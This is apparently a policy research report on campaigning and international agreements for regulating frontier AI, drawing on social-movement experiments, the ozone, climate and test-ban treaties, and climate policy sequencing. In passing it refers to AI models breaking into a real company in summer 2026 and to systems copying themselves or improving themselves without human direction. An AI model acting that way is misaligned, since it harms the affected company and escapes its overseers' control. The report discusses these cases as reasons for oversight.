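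Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *'It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The same article reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, and that possible presidential candidates, among them Newsom and Governor Wes Moore of Maryland, were hurrying to publish AI plans. But Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* gives the summer's hacks as the reason for the bill, and the candidates were reacting to the same news. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for a slowdown that month, so nobody can tell how many of the candidates' plans Sanders and Casar influenced.

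### Making a subject discussable, or a rival look moderate

A demanding proposal may work in two ways, each of which would produce different evidence. The first is by making its subject easier to discuss. A politician who fears ridicule can wait for someone else to mention superintelligence, and each person who mentions it without being ridiculed makes it easier for the next. If this is happening, more politicians should talk about the demanding policy itself. More members of Congress now discuss loss of control or general AI, which is consistent with this effect, but the increase could also be because the technology has become much more alarming since 2023.

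A failed proposal can also make a milder one seem more acceptable. A reporting rule that would have seemed burdensome by itself may seem mild beside a ban, so support for the rule can rise even if support for the ban does not. Political scientists and sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. The effect is negative if the radicals instead make the whole movement look unreasonable. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants, one about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about a moderate group, whose description stayed the same, and another group in the same movement, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied.

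The moderates gained support when the other group used radical tactics such as destroying property. By comparison, the moderates seemed less radical, and participants identified with them more. Radical aims did not drive the effect. This weakens the case for expecting a proposed ban on superintelligence to help a disclosure bill, because Sanders and Casar have a radical aim but entirely conventional tactics.

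Evidence from outside the laboratory also concerns tactics. For *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024), Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after Just Stop Oil activists disrupted London's orbital motorway in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3 to 52.9 percent. It tended to rise more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. The change is small, and the study had no comparison group of people who had missed the protests.

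An older experiment more closely resembles a legislator asking for a lot and then settling for less. Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years counselling young offenders. Everyone refused. The researchers then asked them to take some young offenders to the zoo for an afternoon, and half agreed, compared with 17 percent of students who heard only the small request. Among students who heard about both options and could choose either, 25 percent agreed to the trip. So seeing the requester make a concession seemed to raise agreement more than the contrast between the two requests did.

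A second experiment supported that reading. About 55 percent of students agreed to the small request when the same person made both requests, but only about 11 percent agreed when a different person made the small one. The groups had only about 20 students each, and a governor weighing a bill has to consider lobbyists and an election, so the percentages do not transfer to politics. But the pattern suggests that SB 1047 was better placed to help SB 53 than the Sanders bill is to help another legislator's bill, because Wiener himself asked for less after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and Newsom could treat that as a concession.

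Another group can still use the proposed ban to show that its own position is moderate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar "deserve credit" for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A moderate group might respond this way because it hoped to benefit from the contrast, or because it feared that opponents would associate it with the ban.

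### The cost to modest bills

Opponents of a reporting rule can say that its supporters really want to shut the industry down, and this charge is effective because it is sometimes true. Dickens, for example, wants superintelligent AI banned and values disclosure mainly as a step towards limits on training. A legislator who wants only the reports may reasonably ask what else the rule would lead to.

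A public demand for a pause makes this attack easier, but opponents can make it without one. In October 2025, about two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to win regulations that suited it. Anthropic had supported SB 53, which does not require a pause. In September 2026, when industry leaders themselves were calling for a slowdown, President Trump called such appeals a "conspiracy", as Kuang reported. An opponent willing to say that about the heads of AI companies would probably attack a disclosure bill too.

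A more ambitious proposal is likely to do more harm to a modest one when the same people are behind both. A senator can dismiss a demand for a ban as irrelevant to the bill in committee more easily when it comes from a stranger than when it comes from the bill's own sponsor. This works against the advantage Wiener had in returning with a narrower bill. It may matter that SB 1047 had already failed when he offered SB 53, so opponents could not claim that both were about to become law. Advocates who keep campaigning for a ban while they negotiate a reporting rule are in a weaker position than he was.

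Separate organisations can divide the work, with one asking for the ban and another for the rule. Each then has to decide what to say about the other. If the moderate group denounces the ban, it may reassure a nervous legislator, but it also tells them that even people who worry about AI consider a ban unreasonable. That makes the ban harder to discuss, although one reason for proposing it was to make it easier to discuss.

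### ControlAI and the case for candour

Some campaigners think advocates have worried far too much about seeming extreme. ControlAI, a British campaign group, used to campaign on deepfakes but then began telling politicians directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Its staff cold-email lawmakers, offer a briefing, and ask them to support a public statement in favour of binding regulation. By early 2026, after little more than a year, they had briefed over 150 British lawmakers, and 112 had supported the statement. That January, the House of Lords held two debates, one on extinction risk and the other on a possible international moratorium on superintelligence.

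ControlAI concludes that most politicians had never heard the argument, and that persuading them was the easiest step. Policy experts had told the group that lawmakers would not listen to talk of extinction and that it should discuss current problems instead. In Britain, at least, that advice was wrong. The group's success is also relevant to Samin's worry about hidden motives, because lawmakers who hear the real reason at the first meeting have no hidden motive to discover later.

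The count of 112 supporters is weaker evidence of whether Parliament would pass a law. By one critic's count, only 35 of them sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The rest were in the House of Lords or the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. The critic looked up five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken publicly about superintelligence. Lawmakers who accept a briefing are also likely to be more open to the subject than those who ignore the email, so the high rate of support would probably fall if ControlAI briefed everyone.

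The disagreement is about what politicians will do after they sign. Signing carries little risk for a politician, while backing a law that stops companies from training a profitable model would make powerful enemies. ControlAI plans to ask its supporters for increasingly difficult public actions, which would show whether they are willing to go further. If many of the 35 sponsored a bill or voted against their party's leaders over AI, that would be much better evidence of that willingness than another hundred signatures.

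Critics also argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab, a British research group, ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. These scores are relative and are not percentages of people who would act. Extinction also came last in the American message tests described in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*.

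The same critics cite a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries, but it is weaker evidence for their case. It measured what people worry about, which is a poor guide to what they will act on. AI replacing human relationships was the top concern in the survey, with 60 percent worried, but did badly in the Social Change Lab's trial. Critics also repeat Seismic's finding that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 percent in two years, but a change in wording or in the countries surveyed could explain much of that fall. In Seismic's own results, 70 percent wanted humans to stay in control of decisions, so people's interest in control seems to depend heavily on how a pollster describes it.

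The Social Change Lab's trial also came before the hacks of summer 2026. Messages about extinction do badly in such tests partly because extinction seems remote, and a story about models breaking into a real company does not. The Engagious focus groups held that summer responded well to a story that led from the Hugging Face hack to future catastrophe. Being candid about extinction may therefore work better with the public than it did in March, especially when campaigners start with something that has already happened.

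ControlAI and its critics also have different audiences. In a briefing, a group can spend an hour making its argument to a lawmaker, while a campaign has to get thousands of voters to attend a meeting or vote. Some critics accept this and praise ControlAI's work in Parliament, but want a different message for the public. The two messages would have to be compatible, since a lawmaker who hears about extinction in private will notice if the same group's public campaign never mentions it.

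Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* presents the data centre bill of March 2026 as a pause "to ensure the safety of humanity", but the U.S. Senate draft also covers electricity bills, jobs and local consent. Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws on all of these and required federal approval of AI products before release. In a negotiation, however, federal approval might be the first condition dropped, because many people who object to a data centre near their homes have no particular interest in the AI trained there.

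## Can declarations and talks between states lead to binding agreements?

An American ban on superintelligence would bind only companies that American law can reach, and a senator who expects foreign rivals to keep building it has a good reason to vote against the ban. An international agreement could remove that reason. But governments that disagree about the danger will not sign strict limits, so diplomats often begin with declarations and talks, which are easier to agree to.

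In the framework approach, states first sign a convention that sets a shared aim and commits them to joint research and regular meetings. They leave binding limits to later agreements, usually called protocols. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes*, which draws lessons for climate negotiators, describes how such arrangements can deepen, as members accept stricter duties, or broaden to more countries and subjects. Deepening matters more for catastrophic risk, because a declaration that every country signs but none has to act on will not slow AI training runs.

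The early stage can still be useful. Joint research leaves governments with fewer facts to argue about. If meetings are already scheduled when a shock occurs, governments don't have to spend months deciding whether and where to talk, so they have a better chance of acting before the policy window closes.

### From Vienna to Montreal

The standard success story is the protection of the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In the 1970s chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy it. Governments began negotiating in the early 1980s. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted the first treaty to restrict CFCs in spray cans, which several of them had already done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which it already had. Neither side would adopt the other's rule,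 so the Vienna Convention, signed on 22 March 1985, contained no limits. Its members promised to cooperate on research and monitoring, and the conference called for further talks aimed at a protocol in 1987.

Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze the consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then required developed countries to halve it by the end of the 1990s. In 1990 its members agreed to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for developed countries forward to 1996. Developing countries got ten more years and a fund to pay for the change. In 2016 members added hydrofluorocarbons to the protocol. These CFC substitutes do not deplete the ozone layer, but they warm the climate. Every member of the United Nations has joined the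 protocol.

Two clauses made it easier to tighten the protocol. Members had to restrict trade in CFCs with countries outside it, so a country that stayed out risked losing its suppliers and customers. A large majority of members could also vote to speed up the schedule for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound the countries that had voted against it. Only adding new chemicals required an amendment that each country had to ratify.

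The Vienna Convention's formal obligations can't have produced the Montreal Protocol, because the convention did not take legal effect until September 1988, a year after governments had signed the protocol. The agreement to keep talking and the target date of 1987 probably did help. They meant that negotiators already had a meeting planned when news of the Antarctic ozone hole arrived.

Circumstances helped too. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. These companies could expect to sell substitutes once a rule created the market. American officials also calculated that preventing skin cancers would be worth far more to the United States than cutting CFCs would cost.

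Like CFCs, frontier AI has few producers, but no company can offer a safe substitute that is as profitable and as useful to an army. A government may also believe that giving up frontier training means losing its security, which is a greater loss than a convenient refrigerant.

### Climate change and nuclear tests

The UN climate convention of 1992 followed the same plan with much worse results. Its first protocol, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, required developed countries to cut their emissions by an average of about 5 percent from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The protocol set no limits for developing countries, the United States never ratified it, and it did not take effect until 2005. A summit in Copenhagen in 2009 failed to produce a binding successor. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and has no legal duty to reach it. A paper from the Stanley Center, an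 American policy organisation, calls the Paris conference the first successful major climate meeting in 18 years and notes that global emissions were still rising.

The paper's explanation is that climate policies seem expensive, can hurt a country's competitiveness and have to change core industries such as energy and agriculture. Unlike CFCs, which mattered to a few companies, fossil fuels mattered to nearly everyone. In *Rational Design in Motion*, Thompson treats flexibility as the climate regime's most important feature and examines whether uncertainty produced it. Flexibility lets governments join before they know what a policy will cost, but it also lets them stay for decades without doing much.

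The Partial Test Ban Treaty worked, but it may have made the next arms control agreement harder to reach. By the late 1950s fallout from nuclear tests had alarmed the public, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all tests. They could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. On 5 August 1963 they settled for a treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them without sending inspectors.

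All three countries moved their tests underground, and the United States carried out most of its roughly one thousand tests after signing. Fallout declined, which removed the main reason voters had cared about testing. Governments did not adopt a treaty against all tests until 1996, 33 years after the signing, and it has never taken effect because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

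The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty may have helped lead to the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which refers to it in its preamble. The test ban had shown that the two superpowers could reach an agreement. But both also had strong reasons to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, so they might well have agreed to the 1968 treaty anyway.

### Promises that states would have kept anyway

People who favour the framework approach often point out that states keep most of the treaties they sign. In the early 1990s, some scholars of international law observed that states do so with hardly any threat of punishment. These scholars blamed violations on ambiguous texts, weak administrations and changes that nobody could control, and they recommended better reporting, technical help and ways of settling disputes.

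Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but thought it showed very little, because states can choose treaties that are easy to comply with. Similarly, a school orchestra that rehearses less can still avoid mistakes by playing easier pieces, and a listener who only counts mistakes will conclude that rehearsals are useless. Judging a treaty also requires knowing its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it.

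Deeper agreements are harder to enforce, as a simple model shows. Two countries each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to reduce them. Both gain if both comply, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In an example from Downs and colleagues, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to deter cheating on a 5 percent cut, but even a threat to retaliate forever cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37 percent.

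Their main evidence is that many famous agreements required little. SALT II, a 1979 nuclear arms treaty, let both superpowers increase their total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Even the Montreal Protocol may have changed little, because most of the reductions in CFC emissions came before countries ratified it, and two economists they cite concluded that polluters had been willing to make those cuts anyway. Where treaties required more, cheating was common. Japan systematically broke the naval treaty that followed the First World War, and one of its battleships was 95 percent heavier than announced.

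The claim about Montreal is more convincing for the protocol's first years than for later ones. Developing countries, where demand for refrigerators was growing, would probably not have given up CFCs on the same schedule without the fund and the trade restrictions. This is consistent with the argument about enforcement, since trade restrictions are a form of enforcement, but it also suggests that a shallow agreement can become a deep one.

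The same thing happened in world trade, which Downs and colleagues themselves cite as one of the best examples of cooperation that deepened over time. Under the trade rules that preceded the World Trade Organization, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. When members agreed to much deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings take effect unless every member objected. So the objection is compatible with starting with something easy, provided that states add penalties as they add obligations.

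Another reply is that agreements can change what governments want. *Compliance with International Agreements* (Simmons 1998) reviews the approaches that treat international law and institutions as important. Downs and colleagues concede that new technology, prices and ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined, but add that nobody knows much about how to cause such changes deliberately. A joint scientific assessment is one attempt to do so, and it seems to have worked for ozone.

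A halt to frontier AI training would be about as deep as a treaty can be, because a government that cheated might hope for a decisive military advantage. Ten years of faithfully sharing research and attending summits would be almost no evidence that states would keep such a promise. Talks that produced a way to detect cheating and an agreed response to it would be much better evidence. Detection depends on verification tools that engineers are still developing.

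### What the AI talks have produced

AI's closest counterpart to the Vienna Convention is the Council of Europe's treaty on AI, human rights and democracy, which governments began signing in September 2024. It is legally binding and sets up regular meetings of its members, but it leaves out national security and places no limits on frontier models. Governments have dealt with catastrophic risk mainly through looser processes.

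| Process | Later agreement it could prepare | What it has changed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Common rules for testing frontier models | Voluntary promises by companies; cooperation among testing institutes |
| International AI Safety Report | Agreed thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Officials have a shared summary of the science |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | A framework convention open to every country | A preliminary report and a first meeting |
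| Call for red lines | A ban on a few specific uses or capabilities | More public support, but no agreement |
| Manchester Compact | Duties to report incidents and admit independent evaluators | A British promise to publish draft standards |

The summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In Seoul six months later, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to say which risks they would consider intolerable. California's SB 53 later made this kind of promise a legal duty, so the summits may have done more to prepare for domestic law than for a treaty. Their influence on domestic law is also uncertain, because Anthropic had published its own framework before Bletchley.

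Later summits focused less on catastrophic risks. France called its February 2025 meeting an "action" summit, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration. India held an "impact" summit a year later. The host and agenda change each time, and the summits lack the specific agreement to negotiate and the deadline that the ozone talks had in 1985.

The Bletchley governments also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, an assessment by about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio, which first appeared in full in January 2025. The report recommends no policies by design, which makes it easier for governments to accept but leaves others to decide what level of danger should trigger a limit.

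The United Nations has since set up its own 40-member scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covers the report the panel released on 1 July. The panel warned that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. But the panel must also cover the economy, culture, human rights and child safety, so it can't give all its attention to catastrophic risks.

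The same was true of the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which followed in Geneva a few days later. Hardly any of the written submissions for it had mentioned superintelligence. The dialogue ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). That call changes little because almost no government would object to it.

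Governments made more specific proposals after the hacks of that summer. In September, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). At the UN General Assembly, Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. President Trump told the assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology (Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At a summit in Barbados in November, Guterres urged member states to develop the framework within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks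 worldwide*, 2026).

Other campaigners want something narrower than a general framework. In September 2025 a group of scientists, former politicians and organisations called on governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is something no developer or government may do, such as putting AI in charge of nuclear weapons or releasing a system that can copy itself without permission. Supporters think rival states could accept such limits because each would suffer if another crossed them, as they would from the spread of nuclear weapons. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, pressed for red lines and independent verification in September 2026, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). With weeks left before the deadline, governments had not agreed on any red lines.

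A red line also has to be precise enough for an inspector to tell whether someone has crossed it. Governments can easily support "no loss of control", but it would be nearly impossible to enforce. To limit a measurable capability, they would have to agree on the test, who runs it and the penalty for exceeding the limit. If governments sign only the vague version, the result will look much like the shallow treaties that Downs and colleagues described.

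### Britain's Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

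Burnham's reason was that AI might come to improve itself with little or no human direction. The AI Security Institute had told the prime minister that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably prove they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

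The G20 has the right members, including the United States, China, India and the European Union, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding. Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Trump could perhaps endorse the principle that humans must stay in control, because it creates no international authority. It would be harder to persuade him to accept independent checks, which a binding agreement would need most. The British institute will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, which will show whether "independent" means more than evaluators invited by companies.

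The published outline does not commit anyone to negotiate limits afterwards. A commitment to negotiate them was the most useful thing governments agreed on in Vienna, and Britain would give up little by adding one, because a country can promise to negotiate without promising to accept the result.

The proposal may also delay legislation at home. Britain will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order has some merit, because a British law would reach few of the leading developers and common standards would spare companies from conflicting rules. But the talks could take years or fail, and a British law could serve as a model for other countries in the meantime. Several countries restricted ozone-depleting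 spray cans years before there was an ozone treaty, which gave them a reason to want everyone else to do the same.

### What China might accept

An agreement to restrain frontier AI would achieve little without China. China signed the Bletchley declaration, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. China generally prefers to make rules through the United Nations and stresses developing countries' access to AI. In 2026, Brookings published *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

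*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published by the World Internet Conference in November, is the best recent evidence of what Chinese institutions would support. The conference is a Chinese-led organisation, and the report's contributors include Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Chinese research institutes, as well as experts from Britain, France and elsewhere. The report calls for evaluations that other countries can compare and review, ways to verify that developers keep their safety commitments, and joint responses to incidents. It also calls on developers to set capability thresholds in advance and to keep the ability to shut systems down. It finds that fewer than 30 percent of the 24 countries it reviewed have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

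These proposals overlap considerably with the Manchester Compact, so Britain and China would have something to discuss. But the report explicitly does not represent any country's position, leaves out military AI, and ranks crime, false information and threats to critical systems as more pressing than catastrophe. A country whose developers are behind also has more to gain from restraining those ahead. A better test of the Chinese government's intentions would be whether it let foreign evaluators examine a leading Chinese model before release, in return for similar access to an American one.

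### Would a treaty on autonomous weapons help?

Some people worried about catastrophe support a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, partly as practice for a larger agreement. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute made this case in 2020. States would have to agree that some uses of AI are unacceptable and then decide how to define and police them. Diplomats and military officials would gain experience negotiating over AI, and a rule that humans must control the use of force might make it easier to insist on human control elsewhere. A treaty could also lower the risk of accidental war, even if no further agreement followed.

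More than ten years of talks on autonomous weapons under a UN convention on conventional weapons have not led to a binding treaty. On 21 November 2026, the convention's members failed to authorise negotiations on one, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, but the convention works by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. Members instead gave a group of experts two more years to draft a text, and will decide after that whether it should be binding. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate.

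Negotiators on frontier AI might learn from the talks on autonomous weapons that a consensus rule lets one reluctant power block an agreement, but they could learn that without putting effort into a weapons treaty. The talks could also make a frontier AI treaty harder to negotiate. If governments spend fifteen years on autonomous weapons and end with voluntary guidelines, opponents of a frontier AI treaty will cite the result. Defence ministries that fear losing weapons may come to treat every AI proposal as disarmament, including proposals that would barely restrict them.

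The two problems also differ, so a treaty on one would offer limited lessons for the other. Many countries can build small autonomous weapons, and an inspector may struggle to tell from the outside whether a drone needs a human's permission to fire, since the difference may be a software setting. Frontier training needs large data centres and involves few companies, which should make it easier to monitor. Armies want autonomous weapons because they work as intended, whereas no government wants an AI system that it cannot control. An easy first agreement on AI would therefore probably not be about weapons.

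The 98 states could still write a treaty without the great powers, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined that treaty, but it stigmatised the weapon, and many countries destroyed their stocks. Such a treaty would be of little use for frontier AI, because the companies most likely to train a dangerous model are in the United States and China.

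## Do weak rules lead to stronger ones or take their place?

A weak AI law could lead to a stronger one or make one harder to pass. Governments tightened the Montreal Protocol several times, but the partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963 may have made a full ban harder to reach. People who believe in policy sequencing expect a weak law to remove an obstacle to a stronger one, for instance by giving some group a reason to lobby for it. Others fear crowding out, in which a weak law lowers support for a stronger one because the problem seems dealt with.

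If weak laws lead to stronger ones, places with a weak law should adopt a strong one sooner than similar places without a weak law, and some of the people lobbying for the strong law should have gained from the weak one. If weak laws mostly take the place of stronger ones, support for a strong law should fall once a weak one is on offer, and opponents should cite the weak law as a reason to stop. The same law could do both, reducing support at first and building it later, because voters can lose interest within weeks while an industry that wants more regulation takes years to grow. The later support might come too late if dangerous AI arrives within three years.

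### A cheap alternative to a carbon tax

The best evidence for crowding out comes from six experiments that David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published in 2019. In the first, they asked 201 people to imagine being policymakers and decide whether to introduce a carbon tax of $40 a ton. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing. The other half could adopt the tax, a green default, both or neither. Under the green default, electricity companies would enrol customers in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out.

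Support for the tax was 70 percent when it was the only option and 55 percent when the default was also available. In a repeat with about 400 people, the drop was smaller, from 72 to 63 percent, and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.069). Across all the environmental experiments combined, the average effect was 0.3 standard deviations, which is modest but very unlikely to be due to chance.

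To test whether participants simply disliked adopting two policies at once, the researchers offered some of them a carbon tax alongside an unrelated default that enrolled workers in a pension plan. Support for the tax stayed at about 44 percent, whereas a green default cut it from 45 to 26 percent. People seemed to treat a default as a substitute for the tax only when both addressed the same problem.

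The order of the decisions also affected support for the tax. Of the people who decided on the tax first, 61 percent supported it, compared with 43 percent of those who had already decided on the default. Support for the default was about 86 percent in either order, so at least in this experiment, an advocate could have proposed the stronger policy first without losing support for the weaker one.

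Policy expertise did little to reduce this effect. The researchers also surveyed 641 alumni of Carnegie Mellon University's public policy school, more than half of whom had held jobs involving public policy. Of those who considered the tax first, 76 percent supported it, compared with 59 percent of those who considered the default first.

In the last experiment, considering the default first lowered support for the tax from 70 to 60 percent, but support was 72 percent when the researchers also told people how little the default would achieve. Support for the default hardly changed. Telling people that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes kept support for the tax about as high.

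These decisions were all hypothetical and took a few minutes. Nobody had lived under the default for a year and seen emissions stay high, which might have made a tax more attractive. Research on household habits is also mixed. Seth Werfel found in 2017 that reminding people of the energy they had saved lowered their support for government action on climate change. But *Moderating spillover* (2021), by Gregg Sparkman, Shahzeen Attari and Elke Weber, found that focusing on personal green behaviour rarely reduced support for climate policy and could increase it.

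Like the green default, a disclosure law is cheap and easy to like, and its supporters could copy the remedy by saying how little it does. Newsom came close when he admitted that SB 53 did not do enough. But the headline of Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the framework in a way that the experiments suggest would lower support for doing more.

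### Swiss voters and the petrol tax

A Swiss survey points towards sequencing, although it is weaker evidence of cause. In June 2021 the Swiss were about to vote on a revised CO2 Act, whose most disputed part was a carbon price on motor fuel. Swiss governments had already spent years subsidising renewable power, and some cantons supported electric cars. For *Policy sequencing can increase public support for ambitious climate policy* (2023), Montfort, Fesenfeld and colleagues asked 1,511 voters to rate imaginary packages of climate measures on a five-point scale. The packages included randomly chosen taxes on petrol, heating oil, meat and flights. Voters also said how much existing policies that reward climate-friendly behaviour had influenced them.

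As the petrol tax rose from zero to 0.56 francs a litre, average support fell from 3.04 to 2.66 among people who reported no influence, but only from 3.16 to 3.09 among those who reported some. Across all the packages, an increase of two standard deviations in reported influence was associated with 0.24 points more support.

Charging stations for electric cars showed a similar pattern. As the petrol tax rose, support for the policy packages fell from 3.16 to 2.86 in municipalities with no stations, but only from 2.94 to 2.89 in those with about 2.6 per square kilometre. Support started lower in the places with stations, so it was almost equal in the two groups at the highest tax. Living near chargers seems to have made people less sensitive to a tax without making them more supportive of climate policy overall.

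The researchers randomised the taxes but could only measure whether voters thought earlier policies had influenced them. People who care about the climate may be more likely to use a subsidy and to accept a tax, even if the subsidy had no effect. Montfort and colleagues reply that, if this explained the results, the link between reported influence and support would be strongest among left-wing voters, and they found the opposite. Right-wing voters who reported a strong influence rated the packages 3.6 to 3.7 on average, compared with 2 to 2.3 among those who reported none. This reply is only partly convincing, because right-wing voters who say climate policy changed their behaviour may be unusual among right-wing voters. The researchers describe their results as correlative rather than causal.

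The actual vote was a setback for sequencing. On 13 June 2021, 51.6 percent of voters rejected the revised act. The government went back to subsidies, and in June 2023, 59.1 percent accepted a law built around them. Years of subsidies had not won a majority for the costly step, though opposition might have been even greater without them.

A German experiment suggests why moving from a weak rule to a stronger one is hard. Goerg, Pondorfer and Stöhr (2023), in *Public support for more ambitious climate policies*, asked 15,000 people to rate European climate policy with one target for cutting emissions and then with a stricter one. Support fell, and it fell further when the description focused on a rising carbon price. A control group rated the same policy twice, which let the researchers rule out repeated questioning as the cause. Nobody rated only the stricter policy, so we can't tell from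 the experiment whether the weaker one reduced support for it. But the results suggest that people who already have a policy won't accept a stricter version just because they are used to the current one.

### Small favours and large ones

Advocates sometimes defend weak laws by analogy with the foot-in-the-door technique, in which someone asks for a small favour before a large one. In a 1966 experiment, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser had a researcher ask Californian householders to put a large, ugly sign reading "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17 percent agreed. The figure was 76 percent among those whom a different researcher had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

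Later experiments rarely found such a large effect. Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the available studies in *Fifteen Years of Foot-in-the-Door Research* (1983) and found a small average effect. Nearly half of the studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Jerry Burger's 1999 review, which covered several newer meta-analyses, argued that the results varied because a first request sets off several reactions that can work against each other. Agreeing may lead people to think of themselves as helpful, but a second request can make them feel pushed. The technique can backfire if the same person makes the second request immediately.

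In Cialdini's zoo experiment, the large request came first, and it helped to have the same person make both requests. A legislator who took both experiments literally would personally propose a smaller bill after a defeat, but after passing a small bill would wait a while before proposing a larger one, or have a colleague propose it.

It would be a mistake, however, to apply the foot-in-the-door effect literally to legislatures. The usual explanation for the effect is that doing a favour changes how people see themselves, and a legislature has no self-image to change. Elections also replace some of its members between votes. A first AI law may prompt companies to organise and lobby against a second, whereas a householder who puts a sign on the lawn faces no such opposition. Most of the costs of AI regulation also fall on people other than those voting for it. A governor may feel some pressure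 to be consistent, but could respond by defending the first law as sufficient.

### Industries with a reason to want more

The stronger argument for sequencing is about money rather than psychology. Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step*, by the law professor Eric Biber, explains why governments might begin climate policy with subsidies for particular industries. At first, companies that profit from fossil fuels are powerful and almost nobody profits from cutting emissions. Subsidies persuade investors to build solar farms or battery factories, and the investors then lobby for more climate policy to protect those assets. That policy makes their industry larger, so it can lobby harder. The political scientist Nina Kelsey called this a "green spiral". Production also becomes cheaper as the industry grows, so the next policy costs voters less.

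Germany is one of the main cases in the research by Meckling, Pahle and their colleagues. From 1991, German utilities had to buy renewable electricity at favourable prices, and a law passed in 2000 made the support more generous. Farmers with wind turbines and solar panel manufacturers became a constituency for keeping the support. In 2021, Germany began charging a national carbon price on heating and transport fuels.

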